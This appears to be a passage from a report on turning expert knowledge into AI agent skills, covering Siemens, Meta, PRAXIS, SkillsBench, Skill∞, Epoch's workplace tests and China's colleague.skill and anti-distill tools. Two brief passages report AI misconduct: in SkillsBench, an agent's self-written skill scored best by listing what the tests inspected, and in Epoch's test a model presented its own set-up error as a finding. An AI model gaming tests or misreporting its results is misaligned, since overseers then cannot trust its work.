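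### One rule in two forms

The software expert began every analysis by asking whether the objectives had converged, meaning that the best values found so far had stopped improving. If they have not converged, the study is unfinished. The visualisation expert's rule was to draw converged objectives as solid lines and the others as dashed lines on a history plot, which traces those best values over the run.

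The researchers turned the software expert's rule into Python code and put the visualisation expert's rule into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every request. Here is an invented version of both:

```
IN CODE
def converged(best_so_far):
    then, now = best_so_far[-50], best_so_far[-1]
    return abs(now - then) <= 0.01 * abs(now)

IN THE PROMPT
In a history plot, draw converged objectives as solid lines and
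unconverged ones as dashed lines. Show at most two objectives,
and always mark the best design.
```

Suppose the software has tried 200 battery packs. Over the last 50, the lowest weight fell from 412 to 410 kg, a change of 0.5%, so the function returns "true". The best torsional frequency, a measure of how well the pack resists twisting, rose from 38.0 to 41.5 Hz, a change of 8.4%, so the function returns "false". The system adds both results to the prompt, and the model writes a plotting script that draws a solid line for weight and a dashed one for frequency. The engineer can see from the plot that the run should continue.

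The 50 designs and the 1% are invented. The expert's rule, as Ulan uulu and colleagues report it, contains no numbers. Experts normally judge convergence by looking at the curve, so whoever wrote the function had to replace that judgment with a threshold, and a threshold that works for one simulation may stop another too early.

### What the Siemens test measured

The researchers compared their agent with a language model that could retrieve manuals and code examples but had none of the experts' rules. Twelve people rated the plots from 0 to 3:

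| Plot | Agent with the experts' rules | Model with document retrieval only |
|---|---|---|
| Radial plot, car battery | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Relation plot, car battery | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| History plot, car battery | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| History plot, electric motor | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| Relation plot, suspension arm | 2.50 | 1.42 |
| Mean | 2.60 | 0.85 |

The gap is large, but the comparison favored the model with the rules. In both history plots, the model without the rules drew 14 quantities on a single axis that ran to about 10⁹⁹, which flattened every line. Without those two plots, the means are 2.42 and 1.11. The researchers also chose the five cases from a larger set of tests as representative examples.

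Ulan uulu and colleagues describe their evaluators in more than one way. In their account of the method, one visualisation expert with 20 years' experience judged the plots, while two other experts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the code. The scores in the table, however, come from a group of 12 that included two simulation specialists, several programmers and a business economist with a year of Python experience. Members of the product team also rated the systems, but Siemens kept their ratings confidential.

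Ulan uulu and colleagues call the agent's results "expert-level" because 3 was the most common score in every scenario. But nobody scored a human expert's plots on the same scale, and they report no blind rating like the one in the MYCIN evaluation. Their AI judge also gave the agent higher scores than the human raters did. It gave full marks to the car battery relation plot, for which the human raters' scores varied widely and averaged 2.00.

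### How much of the knowledge was tacit?

Ulan uulu and colleagues present their method as a way to codify tacit knowledge, but they also report that the experts directly stated clear rules that needed no interpretation. Their main example of a tacit principle, which they describe as too dependent on judgment to reduce to a simple rule, is the one about dashed and solid lines. That principle is an if-then rule that a programmer could write in one line of Python. In Collins's terms, it was relational knowledge.

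The rule was still useful. An engineer at Siemens who drew a history plot by hand used the same solid line for both kinds of objective, so the plot did not show what it was meant to show.

Comparisons with the human experts' own plots show more clearly what the interviews missed. For one battery design, an expert coloured the points by material, which made a cheap steel option stand out among lighter aluminium ones. The agent's version marked the best design but was worse at choosing which designs to show. In another plot, an expert showed that one unusual design used aluminium for most of its parts and had no battery glue. The agent could not detect outliers at all, and it had no rule for perceiving which design is odd and why an engineer should care.

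A different kind of interview might have found more. The surgeons who described an operation from memory left out most of their decisions, and *From Junior to Senior* (2026), based on interviews with five senior software engineers, argues that ordinary interviews may capture what engineers do while structured task analysis shows how they think. The Siemens researchers did go back to the visualisation side for more rules when the agent's early plots were uninformative, much as McDermott did with the configurers at Digital. They could also have compared the agent's plots with many of the experts' old ones, as Cho and colleagues did with tutors' replies.

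### Sitting with the senior engineers at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook, went further into the experts' daily work. Its Capacity Efficiency programme aims to reduce the computing power its software uses. According to *Capacity Efficiency at Meta* (Meta, 2026), even a 0.1% regression, a change that makes existing code less efficient, can waste a significant amount of electricity when more than 3 billion people use the product. A detection program catches thousands of regressions every week. Finding the cause of each one and a way to fix it used to take a specialist hours, and there were only a handful of specialists.

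In *Meta turned engineers' judgment into agent skills* (Doerrfeld, 2026), Tommy Tran, the Meta engineer who built the agent platform, says he sits with senior efficiency engineers and writes down the checks they run, the signals they trust and the order in which they investigate. The order is strategy, which MYCIN's rule authors had left implicit in their rules. The signals point the agent to what an experienced engineer would look at, but a list of signals doesn't give it the ability to see that a graph looks wrong.

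Tran kept tools and agent skills apart. Each tool does one job, such as fetching a record of where a program spends its time, searching the code or looking up past changes to settings. An agent skill explains which tools to use for a certain kind of problem and how to read the results. One of Meta's examples is to look for recent schema changes if the affected function handles serialization. Serialization converts data into a form that a program can store or send, and a schema defines which fields the data has, so a new field can mean more work for the function. Meta doesn't state this reason, but a language model can supply it from general knowledge of programming.

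The agent skills change whenever the engineers learn something, but the tools seldom need to. Tran can therefore extend the platform to a new kind of problem without rebuilding it, and the same tools work for both regressions and the search for new savings.

Suppose an engineer adds a line of code that records every request, causing a regression that slows the servers slightly.

1. The detection program notices the slowdown and, mostly by conventional statistics, traces it to the engineer's change.
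2. The agent uses its tools to find which functions became slower and which lines changed.
3. It loads the agent skill for this kind of regression, which advises more sampling, meaning that the program should record only some of the requests.
4. It writes a corrected version and sends it to the engineer who made the original change.

A person has to approve anything that alters the live system. Here that person is the author of the change, who knows what the records were for but may know little about diagnosing performance problems. The author can judge whether a sample of the requests is enough, but may not notice if the agent has picked the wrong line as the cause.

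### Ten hours to thirty minutes

Meta reports that automated diagnosis can cut about ten hours of investigation to about thirty minutes. It does not say how many investigations this is based on, what share of the diagnoses were right or what share of the fixes engineers rejected, and the word "can" suggests a good case rather than an average. The programme as a whole, not the agents alone, has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power.

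*Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports more detailed results for a different Meta system, an agent that investigates failures in the infrastructure behind Meta's recommendations. The engineers who own each service write and maintain its agent skills, and retire those that go out of date. Diviner found the exact cause in 45% of the investigations that the team scored and a useful direction in 60%. These figures overlap, and if every exact answer also counts as a useful direction, 40% of the scored investigations gave the engineers neither.

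Ghosh and colleagues found that incidents took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation when engineers used Diviner. They did not assign incidents to the system at random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of incident involved. As in Tran's programme, people decide what to do about the failure.

Some of the expertise in Diviner concerns what counts as evidence. A search that finds no errors is evidence against a suspected cause only if it covered the right service and period and ran to completion. An experienced engineer knows this without thinking about it, but an agent may treat a search that timed out as one that found no errors, so Diviner's design requires the agent to distinguish empty data from a failed search.

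### Rules that the agent does not know it lacks

Tran's method depends on senior engineers who can explain how they investigate, but many conventions in a large codebase have no one who can explain them. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from specialised software projects. The coding agent OpenHands, running on the model DeepSeek-V3.2, solved 19% of the tasks. It solved only about 23% when also given the source code of everything a correct solution depended on. Summaries that the agent wrote after exploring the project added almost nothing.

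In one task the agent had to write a function that sets up a document-search engine. Its code ran without an error and failed every test, because it broke two unwritten conventions:

- The project puts each user's query into a fixed template before converting it to numbers for matching. The documents have to go through the same template, or the two will not match well. The agent left it out.
- Other parts of the program look up their language model in a shared directory. The function should have added its model there. When those parts find no entry, they switch to a default model without any warning.

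The agent did not look for either convention, and its recorded reasoning gave no sign that it suspected a gap. An agent skill would help here only if the agent first saw that the skill applied.

PRAXIS therefore delivers the knowledge without waiting for the agent to ask. It works in four stages:

1. **Practice.** PRAXIS removes the body of a working function and has the agent write it again. It runs both versions on the same inputs, shows the agent where the outputs differ and allows up to three rounds of revision.
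2. **Recording.** The agent turns the differences into short notes. Each one has a trigger, the convention itself, the evidence for it and a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. **Linking.** PRAXIS attaches each note to the function it concerns, copies it to connected functions where it is relevant, and merges notes that duplicate each other.
4. **Delivery.** When the agent later opens, searches or edits a function, the notes attached to it appear alongside the result, provided that their confidence is at least 0.7.

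When two notes agree, PRAXIS combines their confidences a and b as 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Two notes at 0.5 become one at 0.75, which is enough for delivery. This is algebraically the same as MYCIN's formula for two favourable certainty factors, and it has the same weakness of treating the evidence as independent. One model wrote both notes about one project, so it could have made the same mistake twice.

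| Method, all using DeepSeek-V3.2 | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.1% |
| Trace2Skill, which derives agent skills from an agent's earlier attempts | 25.2% |
| OpenCollab, the best of the rival agents | 27.5% |
| PRAXIS with notes from reading the code instead of practice | 27.5% |
| PRAXIS with a similarity search instead of automatic delivery | 28.2% |
| PRAXIS | 32.1% |

The percentages are consistent with a total of 131 tasks, so PRAXIS solved 42 and OpenCollab 36, a modest lead. The benefit varied with the model. With GPT-5.5, PRAXIS raised the share of tasks solved from 16% to 43%, but with Qwen3.6-Plus only from 26% to 27%. Two engineers checked 75 of the notes and rated their truthfulness 4.28 out of 5 on average.

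Rewriting a function and comparing the results is similar to what finally explained the TEA laser, but this method needs a working original. Siemens has no function that returns the right plot. The notes also describe what the existing code does, so PRAXIS may record a mistake in that code as a convention.

*How Meta Used AI to Map Tribal Knowledge* (Meta, 2026) describes how another group at Meta tried reading on a larger scale, using more than 50 specialised agents to go through over 4,100 files and write 59 short guides. According to one guide, programmers must never remove certain values labelled "deprecated", because older data still depends on them. In a preliminary test on six tasks, agents with the guides made about 40% fewer tool calls, which measures effort more than correctness. Meta warns that out-of-date guidance is worse than none, and automated jobs check the guides every few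 weeks.

More guidance can also make an agent worse. In *The Thin Orchestrator*, Rath, Jindal and Verma (2026) gave one Meta agent all the rules for a data pipeline, and it began applying one subsystem's naming conventions to another. The team then divided the rules among 14 specialised agents, each of which receives only its own.

### Where the next approver will learn

Engineers at Meta who used to spend their mornings tracing regressions can now review an agent's analysis in minutes because they have that experience. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes how people who run large systems improve with experience as they build a mental model of the services, their settings and their past failures. Taking turns on call spreads this knowledge through a team. A new engineer whose investigations all start with an agent's conclusion gets much less of that experience,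 and may never spend two hours on a promising lead that turns out to be wrong.

Engineers are likely to lose the easy cases first. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026) reports that as written playbooks prove reliable, incidents move from supervised to fully automatic handling, which frees engineers to work on new kinds of failure. Beginners would then face the hardest problems without having practised on simple ones. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) raises the same worry about cybersecurity, where future experts have trained by sorting alerts and reading logs. These predictions are reasonable, but neither source measures a loss of competence.

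A team could keep some investigations for people and still save most of the time. If Meta's figures are right, 20 investigations a week would take 200 hours by hand and 10 with the agent. If junior engineers did two by hand and the agent did the other 18, the total would be 20 + 9 = 29 hours, which still saves about 85% of the time. The juniors could then compare their diagnoses with the agent's. Senior engineers would have to find time to go through the differences with them, and LeadDev's *Junior engineers are skipping straight to architect-level thinking* (2026) argues that apprenticeships now depend on that time.

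Meta needs such people for diagnosis as well as approval. Tran plans for each new problem to become a new agent skill, and someone has to diagnose the problem before anyone can write the skill.

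## SkillsBench: measuring what written expertise adds

Siemens tested its experts' rules on five plots, and Meta tested its written guides on six tasks. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) made the same kind of comparison on 87 tasks from eight domains, including software engineering, finance and natural science. AI agents attempted every task both with and without human-written agent skills.

### The same task twice

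Each task consists of an instruction, data files, a reference solution and automatic tests. A run passes only if the agent's output satisfies every test. In one task, the agent has to use official river flow records to identify which measuring stations are at risk of flooding. Most tasks are long. Li and colleagues estimate that 53 of them would take a specialist without AI one to four hours, and another 28 would take more than four.

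The comparison would mean little if the agent skills contained the answers. Contributors had to draw the skills from public collections or their own earlier experience, and automatic checks rejected any skill that included a task's file names, expected results or exact commands. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so an agent had to recognize from their names and descriptions that they applied, as it would in ordinary use.

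Li and colleagues tested 18 set-ups, each a model paired with the software that gives it tools and runs it as an agent. Every set-up attempted each of the 87 tasks three times with agent skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs.

### One failure in four

The average pass rate was 33.9% without agent skills and 50.5% with them, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 set-ups improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

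Gains in points are hard to compare between set-ups that started at different levels, because a strong one has fewer failures left to fix. Li and colleagues therefore also report the normalised gain, the share of the remaining failures that the agent skills removed:

normalised gain = (pass rate with − pass rate without) / (100% − pass rate without)

Agent skills raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running in the agent software OpenHands, from 51.5% to 67.3%. The model gained 15.8 of a possible 48.5 points, a normalised gain of 32.6%, which means the skills removed about a third of its failures. MiniMax M2.7, a weaker model in the same software, gained slightly more points (16.8), but it had 81.9 points to gain, so its normalised gain was 20.5%.

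| Set-up | Without agent skills | With agent skills | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| GLM 5.1 in OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 in OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 | 20.5% |
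| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |
| Mean of all 18 | 33.9% | 50.5% | 16.6 | 25.5% |

MiniMax M2.7 with agent skills did slightly better than GLM 5.1 without them, so written instructions can partly make up for a weaker model. The benefit of skills also depends on the software running the model. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same in Claude Code and OpenHands without skills, but with them it scored eight points higher in Claude Code.

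Agents opened the agent skills available to them in 46% to 99% of runs, depending on the set-up. Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenHands opened them in 141 of 261 runs and passed 69% of those. Its overall pass rate implies that it passed about 34% of the other 120 runs, the same as when it had no agent skills. The agent chose when to open them, so the two groups of runs may have involved different tasks. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened them in 259 of 261 runs and still failed a third of those.

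### Which knowledge helped

The gain varied widely between domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Gain in points | Without agent skills | With agent skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 14 | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% |
| Media production | 5 | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Industrial systems | 14 | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% |
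| Office work | 14 | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% |
| Software engineering | 16 | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% |
| Mathematics and planning | 8 | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% |

Li and colleagues suggest that models have learned a lot about programming and mathematics from their training text, but much less about specialised work such as processing scientific signals. Agent skills may also add little where an agent's tools already give it rich feedback, as Chacko, Islam and colleagues found in *When Skills Don't Help* (2026).

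The flood-risk task had one of the largest gains. Without agent skills, agents used simple thresholds or fitted the wrong statistical distribution, and only 1 of 54 runs passed. With an agent skill that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the exact functions for fitting it, 37 of 54 passed. Another task was to compare hedge funds' holdings using the reports the funds file with the US financial regulator. No runs passed without an agent skill, and 37 of 54 passed with one that explained where to find the filings and how to read them.

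Li and colleagues studied the records of runs on the ten tasks with the largest gains. The useful agent skills tended to contain:

- a working script with sensible default settings, instead of just a description of the method
- the right source of data, and any quirk in how to read it
- the exact format that the output file must have
- a condition that any correct answer satisfies, so that the agent can check its own
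- a description specific enough for the agent to see at once that the file applies

Most of this is relational knowledge in Collins's sense. A hydrologist could easily name the right distribution but may never have mentioned it because every colleague knows it. For the freight company, the equivalent might be a fact that claims handlers know but a model has no way to infer, such as that one carrier's receipts show the printing date instead of the delivery date.

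### Long documentation

The longest agent skills hardly helped at all. Li and colleagues grouped the tasks by the total length of the instructions that came with them:

| Length of instructions | Tasks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 22 | 19.0 |
| Standard | 22 | 21.5 |
| Detailed | 38 | 14.5 |
| Comprehensive | 5 | 0.7 |

Tasks with one agent skill gained 18.0 points and those with two or three gained 19.0, but tasks with four or more gained only 10.1. Li and colleagues conclude that exhaustive documentation adds overhead or conflicting advice. The Meta agent had the same problem when it had to follow every rule for a data pipeline at once.

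The conclusion is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. They compare different tasks, not short and long versions for the same task. Authors may write more about tasks that are harder to explain. Only five tasks had comprehensive documentation.

In a more controlled experiment, *SkillJuror* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested how the arrangement of a skill's instructions affects results. For 82 of the tasks, it compared a single-file version of each skill with a version that split the same content into a short main file and linked supporting files, as Anthropic recommends. Agents with the linked version opened about four files per run instead of one, and passed 17 more of 410 runs, a gain of four percentage points. The links helped less when success depended on an exact output format or a numerical threshold. An author who has already written too much will therefore probably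 gain less from splitting the text into more files than from deciding which parts an agent needs.

### When one correct method is too few

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did slightly worse with agent skills than without. Each task had 54 runs in each condition, so the largest drop, 7.4 points, amounts to four runs, and the smallest listed drops, 1.9 points, amount to one. Several of the 13 drops could be due to chance. The records of what the agents did are better evidence than the scores, and Li and colleagues found three patterns in them.

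In a task on adaptive cruise control, the agent skill recommended a rigorous but heavy optimisation method, and agents that tried it neglected a simpler way to get a valid answer. In an exam-scheduling task, agents followed the skill's general recipe instead of the better approach they would have taken on their own. In a network-security task, the skill required a framework that the agents could not debug when it failed.

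These agent skills all prescribed one correct method without explaining when it was not worth using or what to try instead. MYCIN's rules also lacked these limits because they left out the reasons behind them. The agents tended to follow unsuitable instructions even though they could do the task another way. The best workers in the call centre had a similar problem and did slightly worse once they had a tool that suggested replies.

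Li and colleagues propose that every agent skill state how much computation its method needs, when the method applies and what simpler alternative to fall back on. Most of this information has to come from someone who has seen the method fail.

### Agent skills that models wrote for themselves

Experts write slowly, so it would help if models could write their own agent skills. Li and colleagues tried this with three set-ups. An agent first read the task and wrote agent skills for it, using Anthropic's skill-creator, an agent skill about writing agent skills. It was told not to solve the task. A fresh agent then attempted the task with only those skill files.

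| Set-up | No agent skills | Self-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Agents scored 8 to 12 points lower with self-written skills than with none. Bad advice explains at most part of that loss. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the second agent never opened the skill files. That explains why the skills did not help, but unopened files shouldn't lower the score by 11 points, so part of the loss in those two set-ups remains unexplained. In Claude Code, the agent wrote the skills and did the task in a single run, and on at least one task the writing used up the time it needed for the work.

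Some of the advice was stated confidently but seemed to be wrong. For a task about the mass of a scanned object, the agent wrote that the measurements were in millimetres and built the conversion into a script. The second agent used the script without question in both runs, and its answers were wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-written agent skill warned against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the tests to accept the millimetre reading too, so the data were ambiguous, and the expert's warning settled which unit to use when the model could only guess.

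The best result for a self-written agent skill came from a kind of cheating. The agent wrote the skill inside the environment that the tests would check, and the skill file listed the components the tests inspected.

So the size of the loss is uncertain, but the self-written files clearly could not replace human ones. The agents had to write their advice before they had failed at the task, so they had no information about it that a fresh agent would lack.

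### Learning from the tests

Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, a study from October, gave the model that experience of failure. Their method starts from a template with no specialised knowledge and improves it in a loop:

1. An agent attempts training examples of the task, using the current agent skill.
2. A second agent, the optimiser, reads the record of the attempt. It can also read the tests and the reference solution for the training examples.
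3. The optimiser writes one or two revised versions. For each it states what should improve and what result would prove it wrong.
4. Automatic tests score the revisions, and a separate reviewing agent rejects any that make no real change or that the first agent never opens.
5. The optimiser chooses which version to develop further, or stops. It may write at most four revisions.

The optimiser's own procedure is also an agent skill, and Tao and colleagues had the system improve it in the same way. In one round, the optimiser found that it had been accepting revisions that scored no better than the previous version. It added a requirement to check whether such a revision had made progress on the fault it was meant to fix.

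Tao and colleagues tested the results on 83 SkillsBench tasks with GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, running in Codex:

| Domain | Tasks | No agent skills | Human-written | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Media production | 9 | 55.6% | 68.9% | 84.4% |
| Industrial systems | 11 | 23.6% | 41.8% | 47.3% |
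| Office work | 14 | 68.6% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
| Finance | 9 | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |
| All | 83 | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |

Overall, the automatically refined skills beat the human-written ones by 4.3 points. They kept a lead of four to five points when Tao and colleagues changed the model or the agent software. If the optimiser had not first improved its own procedure, the refined skills would have scored 55.9%, about the same as the human-written skills.

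But the human-written agent skills were well ahead of Skill∞ in science, finance and cybersecurity. On tasks that GPT-6 Luna never solved alone but solved at least 40% of the time with human help, Skill∞'s success rate was only 29%. It did solve 30% of runs on 19 tasks where the human-written agent skills had never worked. The two methods seem to supply partly different knowledge, and a company could use both.

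The comparison was not quite equal, because the human authors had to write for a whole class of tasks and could include nothing specific to the one being tested. Skill∞ tuned each agent skill to a single task, after seeing what failed the tests on the training examples. Human-written skills might also have improved, as R1 did at Digital, if experts had been able to watch the agent fail and revise their instructions.

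### Where the improvement came from

One task was to export the parts of a 3D scene as separate files. With the template, the agent exported all 60 parts correctly but failed on the files that combined several parts. The optimiser looked at the program that had produced the expected answers and found that each part belonged to the nearest named group and that positions had to be relative to the whole scene. It wrote both rules into the agent skill, along with a script that applied them. The template had failed every test run, and the new version passed all five.

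The person who built the task had decided which group a part belongs to and written that decision into a program. The optimiser turned the decision into instructions. In this case, then, Skill∞ still relied on human judgment, but took it from the tests and reference answers instead of from an interview.

Tao and colleagues accept that their method works only where a computer can reliably score the result. The freight company could write a test for the maximum it can owe on a claim, because that is a calculation. A test for whether a refusal was fair would be much harder to write, because an experienced handler would first have to decide many cases and explain what made each decision right. The company could use its past decisions as the reference answers, but the optimiser would then learn the handlers' old mistakes along with their judgment.

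### What the average leaves out

Li and colleagues received 400 proposed tasks and kept 87. They discarded tasks on which agent skills made no measurable difference, and they told contributors that a task should be much easier with agent skills than without. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark for comparing agent skills, but it means the gain of 16.6 points applies to tasks that people chose because written guidance should help. If they had dropped 30 (an invented number) tasks with no gain, including those tasks would lower the average gain to 87 × 16.6 / 117 = 12.3 points.

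The agent skills in the benchmark were also better than most. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 in circulation in spring 2026, up from about 37,000 in January, although they counted a skill twice if it appeared both on GitHub and in a marketplace. About 60% of those they could download were a single file. When they rated agent skills out of 12 for completeness, clarity, specificity and examples, those in circulation averaged 6.2 and those in the benchmark averaged 10.1. A company that downloads an agent skill, or asks a busy employee to write one in an afternoon, should expect a smaller gain than in the benchmark.

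The experiment also did not control for the length of the text. An agent with an agent skill has more to read, and Li and colleagues say that future work should compare it with an agent that receives irrelevant text of the same length. Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the result, because the gains on some tasks were very large. One agent skill raised a task from 1 pass in 54 to 51 in 54.

A more serious limit on the findings is that a program must be able to check every result. This excludes work whose quality depends on a reader's opinion, and affects which advice looks valuable. For example, an agent skill that specifies the exact file format will do well when the tests check the format. Li and colleagues recommend that skill authors focus on details that the tests check and the agent cannot infer. That advice is much harder for an employee to apply when their work goes to a customer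 instead of a test.

### Work that people have to grade

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own work. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the October version of the test gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to the model.

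The two best models in October met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, regard that as failure because all of the work would have needed rejection or revision if a person had submitted it. In November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models again. None met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a high benchmark score did not guarantee that a model could do an employee's work.

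Epoch's study compares models with employees, so it doesn't measure what agent skills add, but it does show which parts of the work the models did worse on. In the October test, they did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. Knowing how much a chart can hold and still look like one of Epoch's is similar to the master baker's sense of how far a loaf may vary. An agent skill could limit the number of labels, but somebody would still have to judge which labels the reader needs.

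In another failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set the limit on their output length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would suspect the set-up first, but a reviewer would have struggled to spot the error from the conclusion alone.

Scoring by a model would let a company without automatic tests run a loop like Skill∞ on any task, but the model might miss mistakes like the one GPT-6 Astra failed to detect in its own work. The optimiser would then never learn to prevent them.

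Epoch now partly automates one step of its work, basic charting. It dropped that task from the October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff could make that decision because they make charts themselves and know what an acceptable one looks like.

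## Colleague.skill and the workers asked to write themselves down

The people who contributed agent skills to SkillsBench were helping a research project, but an employee who writes the same kind of file at work may be helping the company manage without them. Young office workers in China began to worry about this in the spring of 2026, after Zhou Tianyi, a 24-year-old engineer at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, published a program called colleague.skill. It turns a colleague's chats, documents and code reviews into an agent skill.

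The project was partly a joke. Jiang's *Colleague Skill* reports that Zhou built it on a whim in under four hours, and its GitHub description promised departing colleagues "cyber-immortality". Caixin Global's *How AI Is Mining Worker Data to Reshape the Labor Market* (2026) reports a more serious aim, to preserve what Zhou's team knew. Users soon began talking about "refining colleagues", and Zhou was uncomfortable that a tool for keeping knowledge had become a way to replace people.

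### What goes into the file

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, describe how the program works:

1. The user gives the colleague an alias and supplies material, such as chats from Slack or DingTalk, emails, design documents, screenshots and comments on other people's code.
2. A language model extracts two sets of notes. The capability track holds procedures, standards and rules of thumb. The behaviour track holds the colleague's way of writing and dealing with people.
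3. The program saves each track as a file that anyone can edit, and combines them in a SKILL.md that an agent can load.
4. Users correct the result in plain language, and the program saves each correction as a new version.

Here is a shortened example. The order of the checks comes from the paper, and the rest is invented:

```
CAPABILITY
When reviewing code, check in this order: login and permissions,
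input validation, rate limits, response format, exposure of
private data. Leave smaller points for last.
```

BEHAVIOUR
Asks what happens if the operation fails halfway.
States the objection first and the reason after it.

CORRECTION
Scene:    a teammate asks to skip the tests to meet a deadline
Wrong:    agrees, and asks for the tests next week
Correct:  asks which tests are slow, and keeps the rest
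```

Because the tracks are separate, a team can load only the capability track if it wants the review standards without an imitation of the reviewer. A correction to that track replaces the section with the same heading or adds a new section. A correction to the behaviour track takes the three-line form above. The program archives the old version each time, so the team can return to it.

Models in the call-centre and maths studies inferred expertise from chats and tutoring replies. Code reviews are a better source, because a reviewer who rejects code usually has to say why. The agent skill may therefore include some of the reasons that MYCIN's rules lacked, but it will still miss anything the colleague never typed. Once the colleague has left, teammates make the corrections, and they may remember the colleague's standards imperfectly or prefer their own. Zhou et al. acknowledge that corrections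 can build in the editor's bias.

Zhou and colleagues report no test of whether the agent skills do the work well or resemble the person. By late May the project had about 18,500 stars on GitHub, and its public gallery listed 215 agent skills, but they treat these figures as signs of distribution, not quality. A team could run a simple test by holding back 50 of the colleague's old reviews and counting how many of the problems raised in them the agent also finds.

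### An employee who left a copy behind

Companies were already trying the idea. Work in China's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes a gaming media company in Shandong province that trained a model on the chats and working habits of an employee who had resigned, with the employee's consent. The copy answered routine questions, organised spreadsheets, prepared slides and sent calendar invitations, but a source at the company acknowledged that it was not as smart as the person. City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't* reports that the public was less comfortable with the arrangement, and that a hashtag about the company trended on the social network Weibo within hours.

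Such a copy can look more complete than it is when most questions are routine. Suppose it could handle nine requests in ten, all of them ordinary. At Digital, McDermott needed twice as much knowledge for R1's special situations as for the basic task. If the employee's work was similar, the copy would hold only about a third of what the employee knew.

### An agent skill that empties other agent skills

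Within a week of colleague.skill going viral, Deng Xiaoxian, a developer with a legal background, released a tool for employees whose managers tell them to write such files. Luo, Tang and Han report in *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working* that it attracted more than 4 million views in four days. The tool, itself an agent skill, reads an honest file, rates how replaceable each section makes its author, and replaces the valuable parts with vague ones. The employee submits the vague version and keeps a private copy of everything it leaves out.

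ara.so's *Anti-Distill Skill Sanitizer*, a description of the tool for other users, gives this example:

| Written by the employee | Submitted to the company |
|---|---|
| Never put HTTP calls inside transactions | Transaction boundary design should be reasonable |

A transaction is a group of database changes that must all succeed or all fail. While it is open, the database may lock the records it affects. An HTTP call is a request to another computer, which may take several seconds to answer or never answer. If a programmer makes the call inside a transaction, everyone else who needs the locked records may have to wait for the answer. A programmer or an agent can tell from the original sentence exactly what to look for. The replacement is so general that nobody could disagree with it or use it to reject a piece of code.

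A longer example concerns releasing new software. The honest version contains three facts:

- Wang Fang in operations controls a calendar of Fridays on which nobody may release anything, and no document mentions it.
- One part of the test system leaks memory, so engineers must restart it before a load test or the results will be wrong.
- The script that moves customers to the new version fails above 500 connections, so engineers should limit traffic to 200 requests a second during the move.

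The submitted version advises following the release process, validating the test system and managing traffic carefully. It keeps the steps but removes their limits and anything that would help an engineer recognize a wrong result.

A manager might not notice, because the headings and their order stay the same and every sentence is correct. Only someone who already knows about the memory leak would spot the gaps. Vague agent skills are also common without any sabotage, since skills in circulation averaged 6.2 out of 12 for quality in the SkillsBench survey. Kokimemo's *Anti-distill Skill* offers three strengths, depending on how closely the company checks. The mildest keeps about 80% of the core content, for companies that review submissions thoroughly, and the strongest keeps about 40%, for those that only check whether a file arrived.

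A company could catch the stronger versions by running an agent on real tasks with and without the file, as SkillsBench did. This test would probably miss the Friday calendar unless one of the tasks fell on a Friday when the calendar mattered. The company might also have the employee explain the file to a colleague, who would soon ask what counts as reasonable.

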